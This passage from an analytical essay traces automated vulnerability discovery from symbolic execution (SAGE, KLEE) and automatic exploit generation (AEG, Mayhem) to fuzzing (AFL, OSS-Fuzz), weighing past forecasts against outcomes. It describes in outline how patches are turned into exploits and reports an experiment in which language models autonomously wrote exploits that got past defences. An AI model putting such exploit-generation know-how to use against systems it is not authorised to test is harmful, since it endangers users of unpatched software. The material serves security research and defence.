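The total came to more than 500 machine-years of computing between 2007 and 2013. SAGE also required human labor. Bounimova and colleagues report that finding the right settings took much of the time needed to prepare SAGE for a new program, and that a change in Microsoft's compiler once caused failures in 62 percent of about 300 runs. Researchers outside Microsoft started far behind. Heelan (2012), in *SMT Solvers for Software Security*, reported that his research prototype handled about 5,000 instructions a second and took 30 to 40 minutes to trace a typical file-reading program. At that speed, tracing alone would have taken more than three days for the Office run.

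SAGE probably made Windows users safer, though nobody can say by how much. When a company removes a flaw before release, users don't have to install a patch, and attackers can't study a patch to learn about the flaw. Rescorla's argument against publishing fixes therefore doesn't apply to most of what SAGE found in Windows 7.

### Zalewski's objection

By 2015 symbolic execution had been a regular subject at security conferences for a decade, but Michal Zalewski, who wrote the fuzzer AFL, thought it had found hardly any vulnerabilities. In *Symbolic execution in vuln research* (2015), he estimated that fairly "dumb" fuzzing had found around 70 percent of the remote code execution vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer) disclosed in the previous few years. He thought manual work had found almost all of the rest.

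Zalewski gave several reasons. Some of the most cited tools, including SAGE, were closed source, so outsiders couldn't check the results or build on them. Mayhem, a system that also wrote exploits, had found thousands of bugs, but most seemed trivial and were in obscure programs. Researchers often showed that their tools could have found a famous flaw, such as Heartbleed, after someone else had already found it. Zalewski asked why the same tools didn't regularly find new flaws of that importance.

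Parts of this criticism fit the record well. The first SAGE paper highlighted a flaw in Windows' animated cursors that other tools had missed, but Microsoft had patched it in 2007, before the paper appeared. Only one of the 56 serious bugs KLEE found was a security vulnerability, which also supports his argument. The complaint about secrecy applies less to KLEE, whose code had been public since 2009 and whose mailing list had about 200 members by 2013.

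The 70 percent figure is weaker. Zalewski gave it as an impression, without publishing a count, and he had written a competing tool. It also covers only disclosed vulnerabilities, and a flaw that Microsoft removed from Windows 7 before release would normally never appear in a public database. So symbolic execution could find a third of Microsoft's file-fuzzing bugs and still rarely appear in public records.

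Ramos and Engler (2015) provided better evidence for the other side in the same year. Their symbolic execution tool found 77 new bugs in software that practitioners cared about: OpenSSL, the Linux kernel and BIND, a program that many servers use to look up internet addresses. But the two OpenSSL vulnerabilities only allowed an attacker to disrupt a service, and most of the fourteen in the Linux kernel were minor. These flaws were not as serious as Heartbleed, which was the standard Zalewski had set.

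### What the researchers had expected

The papers contain more goals than forecasts. DART was meant to explore all of a program's paths. The KLEE paper's long-term goal was to take any program and "routinely get 90%+ code coverage", though it added that there was still a long way to go. The SAGE team hoped to build a "testing cloud" that would accept applications and report their bugs with little manual work. These goals had no deadlines, so they can't be counted as wrong forecasts.

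Godefroid came closest to giving a date. The title slide of his July 2010 talk, *From Blackbox Fuzzing to Whitebox Fuzzing towards Verification*, showed the three stages named in the title with a time axis from 2000 to 2015. Verification here means showing that a program has no errors of a given kind on any path. The slide is too vague to score as a forecast. It was wrong if Godefroid meant that verification would be possible for ordinary software by 2015, but he wrote only "towards", and SAGE had arguably made progress in that direction.

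Symbolic execution has not fulfilled the hope of exhaustive testing, though researchers have become better at choosing which program paths to check. In 2013 Bounimova and colleagues still described SAGE's search as typically incomplete, and Cadar and Sen concluded that handling very large programs needed more research. The 2025 survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* reports that practical use depends on controlling the method's complexity, for example by analysing only part of a program or combining symbolic execution with other techniques.

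Expectations of practical use held up much better. In 2008 the KLEE paper called it an open question whether symbolic execution had "any hope" of consistently achieving high coverage on real applications. Within five years SAGE had tested hundreds of applications. A forecast of industrial use would have been right about what the method could do, at least for programs that read files. It would also have been right about adoption at Microsoft, but Microsoft had unusually large resources and an unusually expensive patching problem.

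The boldest forecast comes secondhand from Zalewski, who said conference talks often proclaimed the "imminent demise" of simpler tools. He named no speakers, and as a critic he had reason to remember the most inflated claims. Anyone who did predict this was wrong. Zalewski's own forecast, that symbolic execution and similar techniques would shape the future of security, is too vague to score.

Simple fuzzers and more sophisticated symbolic tools ended up being used together. A fuzzer quickly gets through the easy parts of a program, and when it meets a check it can't pass by luck, a symbolic tool can calculate the input it needs. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) describes a system built on this principle. *A fuzzer and a symbolic executor walk into a cloud* (2016) describes how the security company Trail of Bits used its fuzzer and its symbolic tool to supply each other with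 inputs.

Even in this supporting role, the method has become uncommon among the most advanced systems. In August 2025, seven teams competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA contest for programs that find and repair vulnerabilities. All seven ran several fuzzers in parallel, but *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, found that only Team Atlanta used a concolic engine. Team Atlanta won, but it combined so many techniques that its win is weak evidence for any one of them.

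## Turning patches and crashes into exploits: a warning of 2008 and its slow fulfilment

The solvers that help testers calculate crashing inputs can also help attackers. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues used a solver to study security patches. They warned that anyone who received a patch early could turn it into an exploit within minutes and attack computers that had not yet received the patch.

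### How a patch reveals a flaw

Many vulnerabilities exist because a program fails to check its input, and developers often fix them by adding the check, as they did with Heartbleed. Someone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw is and which inputs trigger it, even if the announcement gives no details.

Brumley and colleagues illustrate this with a program that adds two or three to a number and then reserves that many bytes of memory. A 32-bit number starts again from zero after about 4.3 billion, so the three largest inputs make the program reserve almost nothing. A random guess has about a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of hitting one of them. The patch adds a check that the sum is larger than the original number. A solver can calculate an input that fails this check, and that input will probably make the unpatched program misbehave.

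Given a program P and its patched version P′, the task is to find an input that is unsafe in P but safe in P′. An existing comparison program lists the new checks in P′. The researchers' tool works out which conditions an input must meet to reach a check and fail it, and the solver finds such an input. A monitor then runs P on that input to see whether it is unsafe. This test is necessary because the comparison also picks up changes unrelated to security.

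Path explosion was a problem here too. Following one recorded run was quick, but it found no exploit when no input on that path could fail the new check. Analysing many paths together sometimes produced formulas too large for the solver's memory. Two of the five programs tested required a combination of the two methods, in which the tool followed a recorded run as far as the faulty procedure and then considered every path inside it.

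All five programs came from Microsoft. These are the times for the fastest successful method, including the comparison of the two versions:

| Software | Effect of the first exploit | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ASP.NET filter, part of a web server | Read protected files | 28 seconds |
| Windows graphics interface | Crashed the program | 119 seconds |
| PNG image reader | Crashed the program | 131 seconds |
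| IGMP, a network service | Froze the computer | 186 seconds |
| Internet Explorer | Crashed the program | 378 seconds |

The researchers describe all of these as exploits, but most only stopped something from working. For the three that crashed a program, they later gained control by repeating the attack until the program's memory happened to have the layout the exploit required. They also had to confirm the ASP.NET and IGMP results by hand, because their monitor could not detect those kinds of harm.

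### The warning and the practitioners' reply

Windows Update delivered patches gradually, which avoided a surge in traffic. Brumley and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 24 hours passed before 80 percent of the observed computers had checked for a new patch. Slammer, an earlier worm, had reached most vulnerable machines within minutes. Brumley and colleagues concluded that people who had received a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit", and that software makers should immediately rethink how they distributed patches.

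They discussed three remedies. Software makers could disguise what a patch changed, but better comparison tools might still find the changes. Makers could encrypt the patch and release a short key once most computers had received it, but this would delay the fix and leave out offline computers. Computers could also pass the patch to one another to spread it faster, though perhaps still not fast enough.

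Practitioners thought the paper overstated its results. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) divides the work into five steps: finding what changed, finding values that make the old code fail, getting those values to the code inside a real file or message, turning the failure into control of the machine, and adapting the exploit to different versions of the target. The security firm said the tool automated only the search for failing values, which rarely takes an expert more than a few minutes. It said getting the values to the faulty code was usually the hardest part, and gaining control could take days.

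That count is a little harsh. For Internet Explorer, the tool started from a recorded visit to a web page, so it also dealt with part of the route to the faulty code. But the firm was right that a crash is not a working exploit.

Errata Security agreed that patches were dangerous, because people were already working out exploits from them by hand. For a major flaw, it expected someone to have a working exploit within 24 hours of the patch. The firm reverse-engineered patches a couple of times a month, and Dale Peterson's *automatic patch based exploit generation* (2008) describes this as a monthly routine for many researchers. Skilled attackers could therefore already take advantage of staggered distribution. Automation would mainly help attackers without such skills, or make it worthwhile to exploit minor patches that nobody bothered to study by hand.

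### From a crash to a working exploit

A patch shows an attacker where to look. Without one, the attacker has to find a flaw, often by making the program crash, and then work out whether the crash can be exploited. Heelan, whose slow symbolic prototype from 2012 appeared in the previous section, had studied this problem for the master's thesis he announced in *Game Over! Thank you for playing Academia* (2009). His method recorded the conditions that led to a crash, added a condition describing a successful attack, and used a solver to find an input that met them all.

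Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, combined the search for flaws and the writing of exploits in one system. It looked for an input x that satisfied

Π_bug(x) ∧ Π_exploit(x) = true

The first condition means that x makes the program break a safety rule, for example by writing outside its proper memory, and the second means that x also redirects the program to the attacker's instructions. These usually opened a shell, a prompt at which the attacker can run any command. The system then ran the exploit to see whether a shell appeared.

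AEG limited the number of paths by skipping those unlikely to lead to an exploit. For instance, it could ignore inputs too short to overflow any of the program's fixed-size storage areas. It also searched more thoroughly along paths where it had already found a harmless mistake, on the theory that the programmer had probably made others nearby. AEG used KLEE as its engine, but KLEE alone found only one of the bugs that AEG exploited.

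The system produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source projects, taking an average of 114.6 seconds for each. Half took about 15 seconds or less, and the slowest took 21 minutes. Ten needed no help from the user. For five others the user had to specify how the input began, and for one the researchers supplied an almost complete web request. The researchers had chosen the programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities, but two exploits used unreported flaws. Both depended on settings on the user's own computer, and the researchers admitted that such attacks were usually "not terribly exciting".

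AEG needed source code and handled only two simple, old-fashioned classes of memory flaw. It did not try to overcome common defences, and it had been shown to work on mostly small programs with those defences off. The claim that it was "unfounded" to believe untrained attackers would struggle to create zero-day exploits therefore went well beyond the evidence.

The same group's next system, Mayhem, did not need source code. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) reported exploits for 29 programs, 22 on Linux and seven on Windows, including two with unreported flaws. Each exploit took between two seconds and almost four hours to produce. When memory ran short, Mayhem saved unfinished paths to disk so it could resume them later. For ten of the programs, however, the researchers gave it an input already known to cause a crash. Like AEG, Mayhem targeted simple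 flaws and made no attempt to bypass modern defences.

A test on Debian, a free operating system, shows how few crashes are useful to an attacker. The group's review *Automatic Exploit Generation* (2014) describes a crude fuzzer that ran 1,168 Debian programs for a total of 13 minutes and produced 756 crashes. These came from 52 distinct bugs, only five of which would let an attacker take control of a program. Mayhem wrote exploits for four of the five, each in under half a minute. It failed on the fifth because one unnecessary condition overwhelmed the solver.

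The review was more cautious than the 2011 paper. It said the field was "in its infancy" and could not yet produce "weapons-grade exploits" for arbitrary programs, especially large ones such as Internet Explorer. But it was more hopeful than some researchers were. Its example of the pessimists' view was a 2012 paper co-written by Heelan.

### What $21 bought

The group later ran Mayhem on all of Debian. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, reports that Mayhem analysed 37,391 programs in three years of processor time and found 13,875 new bugs. It produced shell-opening exploits for 250 of them. Brumley puts the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit.

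These two prices don't fit the totals. At 28 cents each, 13,875 bugs would cost $3,885, or less than $16 for each of the 250 exploits. The prices better fit an earlier stage of the project, when the totals in the review were more than 13,000 bugs and more than 150 exploitable ones. The difference is small, but the prices also leave out most of the labor. In their first large test of Debian, the researchers spent most of their time on practical problems such as working out whom to tell about each bug. By 2014 they had reported 1,043 crashes, and developers had fixed 162 bugs.

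Most of the exploits were probably of little use to an attacker. In that first test, the researchers supplied inputs through commands, files and the keyboard, but not through a network. Someone who can already type commands on a computer gains little by exploiting a program to do the same, unless that program has greater privileges than they do. The review's main example was a program that attackers could not normally reach.

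Brumley compared the $21 with the $145,000 that a hacker known as Loki won for three exploits at a 2016 contest. That is about $48,000 per exploit, or 2,300 times as much. But Loki had broken into fully updated versions of Chrome, Edge and Safari, and prize money doesn't measure cost. Brumley also ran ForAllSecure, the company that developed Mayhem further and won the Cyber Grand Challenge with it, so he had a commercial reason to stress how cheap automation was. His figures are good evidence that a machine could check a whole operating system cheaply, but we can't infer much from them about the cost of attacking a browser.

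### Why mass automation did not follow

Modern defences were one obstacle. Data execution prevention stops the processor from running bytes the program stored as data, so an attacker can't simply send instructions and run them. Address space layout randomisation moves parts of a program to unpredictable places in memory, so the attacker doesn't know where to redirect it. In 2011 members of the group had shown that software could adapt some existing exploits to get past both, but only if the program left some of its code in a fixed place.

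The early systems also covered a narrow range of flaws, mostly overflows on the stack. The stack is an area of memory where a program keeps temporary data next to the address it will return to, so an overflow there can directly replace that address. Overflows on the heap, which holds memory that a program requests as it runs, are harder to exploit. What lies next to the overflow depends on everything the program has requested and released before, so an attacker has to arrange the heap first. In *Exploit generation, a specialisation of testing?*, Heelan argued that research on generating tests would probably never solve this, since testers have no need to arrange memory for an attack.

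Heelan later decided that the whole approach, including his own 2009 work, had a conceptual flaw. He explained in *PhD Thesis* that the early systems tried to turn a crashing input into an exploit in one step. A human expert usually throws most of that input away and writes a small program with several stages, one of which might let the attacker read or change chosen parts of memory. In 2016, he found no automated system that worked this way, and none for browsers or operating system kernels.

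He then built a system called Gollum, which split the work into stages and used methods resembling fuzzing for each. It first assumed a convenient arrangement of the heap and checked whether an exploit would be possible, and only then looked for a way to produce that arrangement. He tested it on ten flaws in the PHP and Python interpreters. In his doctoral thesis, *Greybox automatic exploit generation for heap overflows in language interpreters*, he still described automatic exploitation of such flaws as "a largely open problem".

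Many attackers did not need any of this, because they could reuse a published exploit, steal a password or pay someone who could reverse-engineer a patch in a day. Many valuable targets also had weaknesses other than the memory errors that AEG and Mayhem looked for. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that nearly a third of the 495 vulnerabilities that the security firm VulnCheck newly identified as exploited in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the software behind many websites. These systems are usually written in languages that prevent such memory errors, so even a perfect version of either tool would have been little help against them.

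### Heelan's second view, January 2026

In 2019 Heelan expected people to remain closely involved. He thought future systems would rely less on full automation than on templates, partly finished exploits with some gaps for software to fill and others for a human expert. He set no date, so the forecast can't be scored as wrong, but his own later experiment was evidence against it.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 an unreported flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. An agent he had built on Opus 4.5 had found the flaw. Without human help, the models wrote more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios with various modern defences switched on. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

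Most tasks took less than an hour, and a full attempt with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a file to disk although the interpreter had no functions for this and several defences blocked the usual alternatives. It succeeded in just over three hours. That run cost about $50, or nearly $150 including the others Heelan ran alongside it. Both figures exceed Brumley's $21, but the target had protections that Mayhem never tried to overcome.

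The way the models worked supports Heelan's diagnosis of the older systems. The models first built a means of reading and changing the interpreter's memory, then used it to construct the rest of the attack. They treated exploitation as a programming task with several stages and, unlike the older systems, did not need a human to supply missing steps.

Heelan named two limitations. QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox and is at most a tenth as complex. The models also relied on known weaknesses in the defences, as human experts usually do, rather than finding a general way to break them.

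Heelan therefore forecast the "industrialisation" of hacking, in which an organisation's ability to develop exploits and break into networks would soon depend on how much AI computation it could buy, instead of how many hackers it employed. A task can be industrialised in this way only if an AI agent can search for solutions on its own and has a fast, reliable way to check them. Exploit development meets both conditions, because the agent can practise on its own copy of the software and a program can test whether the attack worked. Heelan wrote that he would be more surprised if exploit development did not become industrialised than if it did.

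He was less sure about what happens inside a victim's network, where one wrong move can alert the defenders and end the operation. He suggested watching for companies that sell AI agents to run other companies' live computer systems, where irreversible mistakes also have serious consequences. He gave no date beyond "the near future", but his forecast is easier to check than most from the symbolic execution years because he predicted a measurable change and gave a sign to look for.

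### Patches into exploits in 2026

By November 2026 someone had built the kind of tool that Brumley and colleagues had warned about. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had found an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits. The tool's purpose is weak evidence of how well it works, but Heelan's experiment had already shown that language models could do the part that Errata Security considered hardest to automate after finding a route to the flaw.

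The 2008 paper's claim about capability was already true at the time for inputs that crash a program or expose files. For exploits that get past modern defences, it came true well over a decade later. The warning that early recipients of a patch could compromise most of the remaining computers is too vague to score, because it described what attackers could do without predicting that they would do it.

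VulnCheck found that the average time between a CVE's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, CyberScoop reported. Both averages are much longer than the 24 hours that Errata Security expected in 2008, and the first attacks on Heartbleed came less than a day after its patch. But those examples concern major flaws, while VulnCheck's averages include flaws that attackers ignored for months or years.

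Two firms can also get very different results from the same attacks. Suppose attackers first exploit eight flaws one day after publication, another after 30 days and another after 762 days. The mean time to exploitation is 80 days, but the median is one day. Now add two zero-days that attackers first exploited 100 days before publication. A firm that counts each as minus 100 days gets a mean of 50 days, one that counts them as zero gets about 67, and one that leaves them out still gets 80.

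The measured interval also depends on which dates are used, because a patch may come out before its CVE entry, and the first attack anyone notices may not be the first that happened. A half-year average can be misleading if it covers only flaws both published and exploited within those six months, because no interval can then be longer than about 180 days. The average could therefore be lower than the previous full year's even if attackers had not become any faster.

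An average is also a poor measure of how many users had time to install a fix. In the example above, the mean was 80 days, but attackers would have begun exploiting nine of the ten flaws within 43 days, the time organisations in Verizon's study typically took to fix a critical flaw.

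## Fuzzing and its contests: the simple method that outran the forecasts, 1990 to 2022

The crude fuzzer that crashed Debian programs 756 times in 13 minutes used an idea from 1988. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working from home over a telephone line during a storm, and noise on the line added stray characters to what he typed. Everyday programs crashed on receiving them, and he was surprised enough to start an experiment.

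### Thirty years of random input

Miller and two students wrote a program called fuzz that produces random characters, and fed its output to 88 UNIX utilities, the small programs that come with the operating system for jobs such as editing and sorting text. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) reports that between 24.5 and 33.3 percent of the utilities crashed or hung on each of the six systems tested fully. IBM's AIX, which had been through commercial testing, had the lowest failure rate, but only by a small margin.

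One of the most common causes was that a program wrote past the end of the memory set aside for its input. Some utilities read their input with gets, a C function that cannot limit how much it copies. The Internet worm, which disrupted much of the internet in 1988, had entered computers through the same function.

Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020) recall in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* that the first reviewers were "outright hostile and insulting", and that many testing specialists still considered the method suspect in 1995. The 1989 paper had forecast that random testing would probably be more widely used than formal procedures, at least in the near term. The forecast was right about adoption, but adoption came later than predicted, since by Miller's account there was no early rush to use the method.

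His group repeated the test several times. *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) still found a "distressingly large number" of crashing utilities, although the free Linux and GNU programs did much better than the commercial ones. By 2020 fuzzing was widespread, and the researchers hoped that flaws this easy to find would be less common, "even rare".

| System | Earlier failure rate | Failure rate in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
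| Six UNIX systems of the late 1980s | 24.5–33.3% | Mostly obsolete |
| Linux | 9% (1995) | 12% (9 of 74) |
| macOS | 7% (2006) | 16% (12 of 76) |
| FreeBSD | No earlier figure | 19% (15 of 78) |

The hope was wrong, but differences between the tests weaken the evidence for a rise in failures. The earlier tests used inputs of up to 100 kilobytes, while the 2020 test used inputs of up to about 100 megabytes, and several utilities failed only on the larger inputs. Excluding those failures, 6 of 74 utilities failed on Linux (8 percent), 8 of 76 on macOS (11 percent) and 10 of 78 on FreeBSD (13 percent). The selection of utilities had also changed. Linux was probably about as fragile as it had been 25 years earlier, and macOS was probably somewhat more fragile than in 2006.

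The 2020 test no longer found crashes from dangerous input functions such as gets, from division by zero, or from mishandling the end of a file. Array and pointer errors remained common, as did the failure to check whether an operation had succeeded. One likely reason is that a project can ban gets by searching for its name, while programmers have to handle array limits correctly every time they write a loop.

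Five utilities that had failed in an earlier study failed again, but none for the same reason. Developers had apparently fixed individual flaws without changing the habits that caused them. Other flaws had never been fixed. The crashes in ctags and indent, two tools for programmers, came from mistakes made in 1994 and did not need the larger inputs. Anyone could have found these flaws with Miller's free program, so they remained more because developers did not use it than because it could not detect them.

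Miller and colleagues also tested 14 utilities that volunteers had rewritten in Rust, a memory-safe language. None crashed and three hung, though at least two of those were only extremely slow. That fits the claim that such languages prevent memory errors, but 14 simple programs are a small sample. A crash in a text formatter is also rarely a vulnerability, so these rates are a better measure of careless programming than of security risk.

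### How AFL finds its way into a program

Purely random input rarely gets far. When Miller's group tested graphical programs in 1995, most random messages never got past the code that checks the message format, and the group found more bugs by making the input more nearly valid. This normally requires someone to describe the format to the fuzzer. AFL, which Zalewski first released in November 2013 according to the textbook chapter *AFL*, usually makes such a description unnecessary. It works in a loop:

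1. The user supplies one or more sample files, called seeds, and AFL puts them in a queue.
2. AFL takes the next file and cuts out parts that make no difference to how the program behaves.
3. It makes many altered copies by flipping bits, adding small numbers, inserting troublesome values such as zero, deleting pieces, or joining parts of two files.
4. It runs the program on each copy and records every jump from one block of code to another.
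5. If a copy causes a jump that no earlier file caused, or causes a known jump a markedly different number of times, AFL adds it to the queue. It discards the rest, but saves any file that causes a crash.
6. It returns to step 2.

Suppose a program accepts a file only if the first four bytes spell a particular word, and checks them one at a time. A random file has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing. But a file with the right first byte reaches the second check, which is a new jump, so AFL keeps that file and makes further changes to it. Each byte then takes about 256 tries, or roughly a thousand for all four. Even if AFL has to pick the right position among a thousand bytes by chance, it needs only about a million tries.

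The trick fails if the program compares all four bytes at once, because a file with three correct bytes looks no better than one with none. The five-line program used earlier to explain symbolic execution has a check of this kind, and systems like Driller turn to a solver for such checks.

AFL also avoids path explosion because it tracks individual jumps rather than whole paths. If a run makes familiar jumps in a new order, AFL doesn't count it as new. The queue for most programs grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 files, according to *Technical Details*, documentation that AFL++ inherited from its predecessor, AFL. But AFL may throw away a file whose unusual order of events would have led to a flaw.

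The same document describes a test on the program patch, starting from a dummy text file that triggered 163 different jumps. Blind fuzzing reached 265, and AFL reached 2,597 in a comparable number of cycles. This was Zalewski's own test on one program, but the tenfold difference is too large to be explained by favourable settings.

### Why speed often beat cleverness

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran a fuzzer on 263 open-source programs that each handled more than 1,000 inputs a second. At 1,000 inputs a second, a fuzzer tries 3.6 million an hour. In the Office run described earlier, SAGE, Microsoft's symbolic tool, took about an hour to produce 2,980 test files. On a program that handles 1,000 inputs a second, a tool as slow as SAGE would match the fuzzer only if each of its files were about 1,200 times as likely as a fuzzer's input to find something new.

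Large applications are much slower to run, which favoured SAGE, because a fuzzer that can try only one input a second needs to choose its inputs well. Earlier work by Böhme and Soumya Paul had made the general point that even the most effective method loses to random testing if it takes too long to produce each input. A more sophisticated method's inputs therefore have to be good enough to make up for the time spent generating them. This is especially hard on small programs, where random testing can run many inputs in that time.

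Zalewski designed AFL with this in mind. AFL starts a program once and then clones the running copy for each input, which usually makes testing 1.5 to 2 times as fast. It abandons inputs that take about five times as long as normal, on the assumption that it will find a faster input that reaches the same code. He described the tool as a "collection of hacks" and said its only governing principles were speed, reliability and ease of use.

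Ease of use probably mattered as much as speed. A team could try AFL in an afternoon, while SAGE took far longer to set up. In AFL's documentation, Zalewski again dismissed symbolic execution as a practical alternative to dumb fuzzing, which was fair for ordinary users at the time. It is less clear which parts of AFL made it successful. Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues observed in *Registered Report* that people often copied the whole design even though many of its internal choices were untested.

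### OSS-Fuzz

Heartbleed led Google to offer fuzzing as a free public service, according to *OSS-Fuzz*, a talk by Serebryany, one of the engineers behind the service. It runs fuzzers on important open-source projects around the clock, reports the bugs they find privately to the developers, and checks whether the fixes work. Developers normally have 90 days before a report becomes public.

OSS-Fuzz combines fuzzers with sanitizers, which are added checks that stop a program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. A sanitizer would catch a Heartbleed-style read that otherwise causes no crash. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) describes a memory error in FreeType, a library that displays text on more than a billion devices. OSS-Fuzz found the error a few hours after a developer introduced it, and the developer fixed it within the day. Like the flaws that SAGE removed before the release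 of Windows 7, this one probably never reached most users.

The announcement stated two ambitions. Google wanted to make fuzzing "a standard part of open source development" and believed the approach would bring "real improvements" in security and stability. The counts since then have grown enormously:

| Date | Projects | Bugs found | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Several | 150 | Not given |
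| May 2017 | 47 | More than 1,000 | 264 potential |
| 2020 | More than 160 | About 11,000 | Not given |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | More than 50,000 | More than 13,000 |

The 2017 figures come from *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017), the 2020 figures from Böhme and Falk, and the latest from OSS-Fuzz's project page. Enrolment has since passed 1,300 projects, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*.

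A forecast that machines could find thousands of flaws in widely used software would thus have been right. Google's hope for adoption is too vague to score, because 1,300 projects include much of the most important open-source code but only a tiny part of the total. The forecast of real security improvements is also too vague. Ding and Le Goues's *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and found that the service often caught bugs quickly and that developers often fixed them quickly. This shows that the process works, but nobody knows how many of those bugs an attacker would have used.

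ImageMagick, a widely used set of image tools, shows how easily people overestimated what earlier fuzzing had achieved. The security researcher Hanno Böck had written that, after a review by Google, it had no fuzzing issues left that were trivial to find. Gaynor writes in *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* that he and Paul Kehrer added it to OSS-Fuzz in December 2017 and its offshoot GraphicsMagick two months later. The service found security issues in each within hours, and eventually more than 425 across both.

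### What OSS-Fuzz missed

In 2023 attackers exploited a serious flaw in libwebp, an image library used by Chrome and Safari. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* points out that Google's fuzzers, including OSS-Fuzz, had not flagged it. The flaw was a memory error, which fuzzers are normally good at finding.

Other misses came from the harness, the small program that passes a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. A fuzzer can't find anything in a function that no harness reaches, however many machines it runs on. In 2024 Google said that a harness written by a language model had exposed an OpenSSL flaw that had probably been in the code for two decades, and that the existing harnesses, written by people, could not have exposed it (The Hacker News, 2024). The flaw was less serious than Heartbleed, with a severity score of 4.3 out of 10. But OpenSSL had been one of the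 first projects in OSS-Fuzz, so about seven years of continuous fuzzing had missed it.

Harnesses can also contain mistakes. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes an audit of 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses that led to 53 proposed repairs, of which 45 were verified or merged. Two of the repaired harnesses exposed bugs in the software they tested, including a 25-year-old out-of-bounds memory read in OpenSSL.

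A fuzzer may run a piece of code and still miss a flaw in it, which Google gave as one reason the old OpenSSL bug had lasted so long. It is therefore hard to judge how safe a project is from its enrolment in OSS-Fuzz without also knowing which functions its harnesses call and with what inputs.

### The price of the next flaw

Böhme and Falk found that twice as many machines can find the same flaws in about half the time, but that finding linearly more flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines.

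The reason is how rare the triggering inputs are. If each random input has a chance p of triggering a flaw, the chance that a fuzzer has found it after n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a flaw with p of one in a million, that chance is 63 percent after a million inputs and 86 percent after two million. A campaign of n inputs finds most flaws whose p is well above 1/n and misses most of those whose p is well below it. If about as many flaws have a p between one in a million and one in two million as between one in two million and one in four million, and so on, each doubling of the number of inputs finds about the same number of new flaws.

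Suppose a defender with 1,000 machines finds ten flaws in 30 days, and each doubling of machines adds one more:

| Machines | Flaws found in 30 days | Time to find the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 days |
| 2,000 | 11 | 15 days |
| 4,000 | 12 | 7.5 days |
| 32,000 | 15 | 22.5 hours |
| 1,024,000 | 20 | 42 minutes |

Finding the twentieth flaw alone requires another 512,000 machines, while an attacker who wants only the first ten can find them within an hour with enough machines.

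Böhme and Falk based their result on more than four years of processor time. Besides the 263 programs, they tested 25 that each contained a known vulnerability and ran AFL on six others. The straight-line relation between new finds and doublings fitted most of the data closely. On three of the six AFL programs the returns were even worse, and on the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code than eight. Progress on one program, libxml2, unexpectedly sped up for a time.

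The researchers didn't run thousands of machines. They recorded what one machine found over time and counted doubling its speed as doubling the number of machines. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead, so real fleets would do worse. There is also less evidence on vulnerabilities than on code coverage, since the vulnerability evidence comes from those 25 programs. But *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a separate seven-day experiment in which coverage followed the same pattern, growing roughly with the logarithm of time.

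### What this implied for attackers and defenders

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding flaws, and that Google then runs 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five new critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most about five more. With 5 million machines, they write, the attacker would have at most about a 15 percent chance of finding one.

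The 15 percent figure looks like a mistake. If a hundredfold increase brings five flaws, a doubling brings 5 × log 2 / log 100, or about 0.75, which means a roughly even chance of at least one. The published figure would be right if the hundredfold increase had brought only one flaw. The main conclusion still holds, because an attacker who has to double a fleet of millions for an even chance of one flaw will usually look for another way in.

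Fuzzing a program first and fixing the flaws found therefore makes the next flaw harder to find for everyone who uses the same method. This favours large defenders such as Google, and those who act quickly, because flaws in newly written code are still easy to find. Attackers have the advantage with software that nobody has fuzzed, because a few machines are enough to find most of what a fuzzer will ever find.

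Fuzzing is easy to repeat, which also matters to Rescorla's dispute about disclosure. If a defender's fuzzer finds a flaw, an attacker running a similar fuzzer will probably find it too, so the rediscovery rate should be higher for these flaws than for flaws that people find by reading code.

An equally equipped attacker can still, by chance, find some flaws that the defender missed, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The result also holds only for a given fuzzer. Andrey Konovalov and other practitioners replied to Böhme and Falk that the way to find new bugs faster is to build a better fuzzer. Cornelius Aschermann said that a fuzzer that uses the grammar of its inputs can reach more code with a fraction of the computing power. Böhme and Falk agreed, and concluded that buying more machines is not the solution once new bugs become scarce. A better method changes how likely each flaw is to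 be found, so whoever has it first can usefully search a program that everyone else considers exhausted.

### Whether language models change the premise

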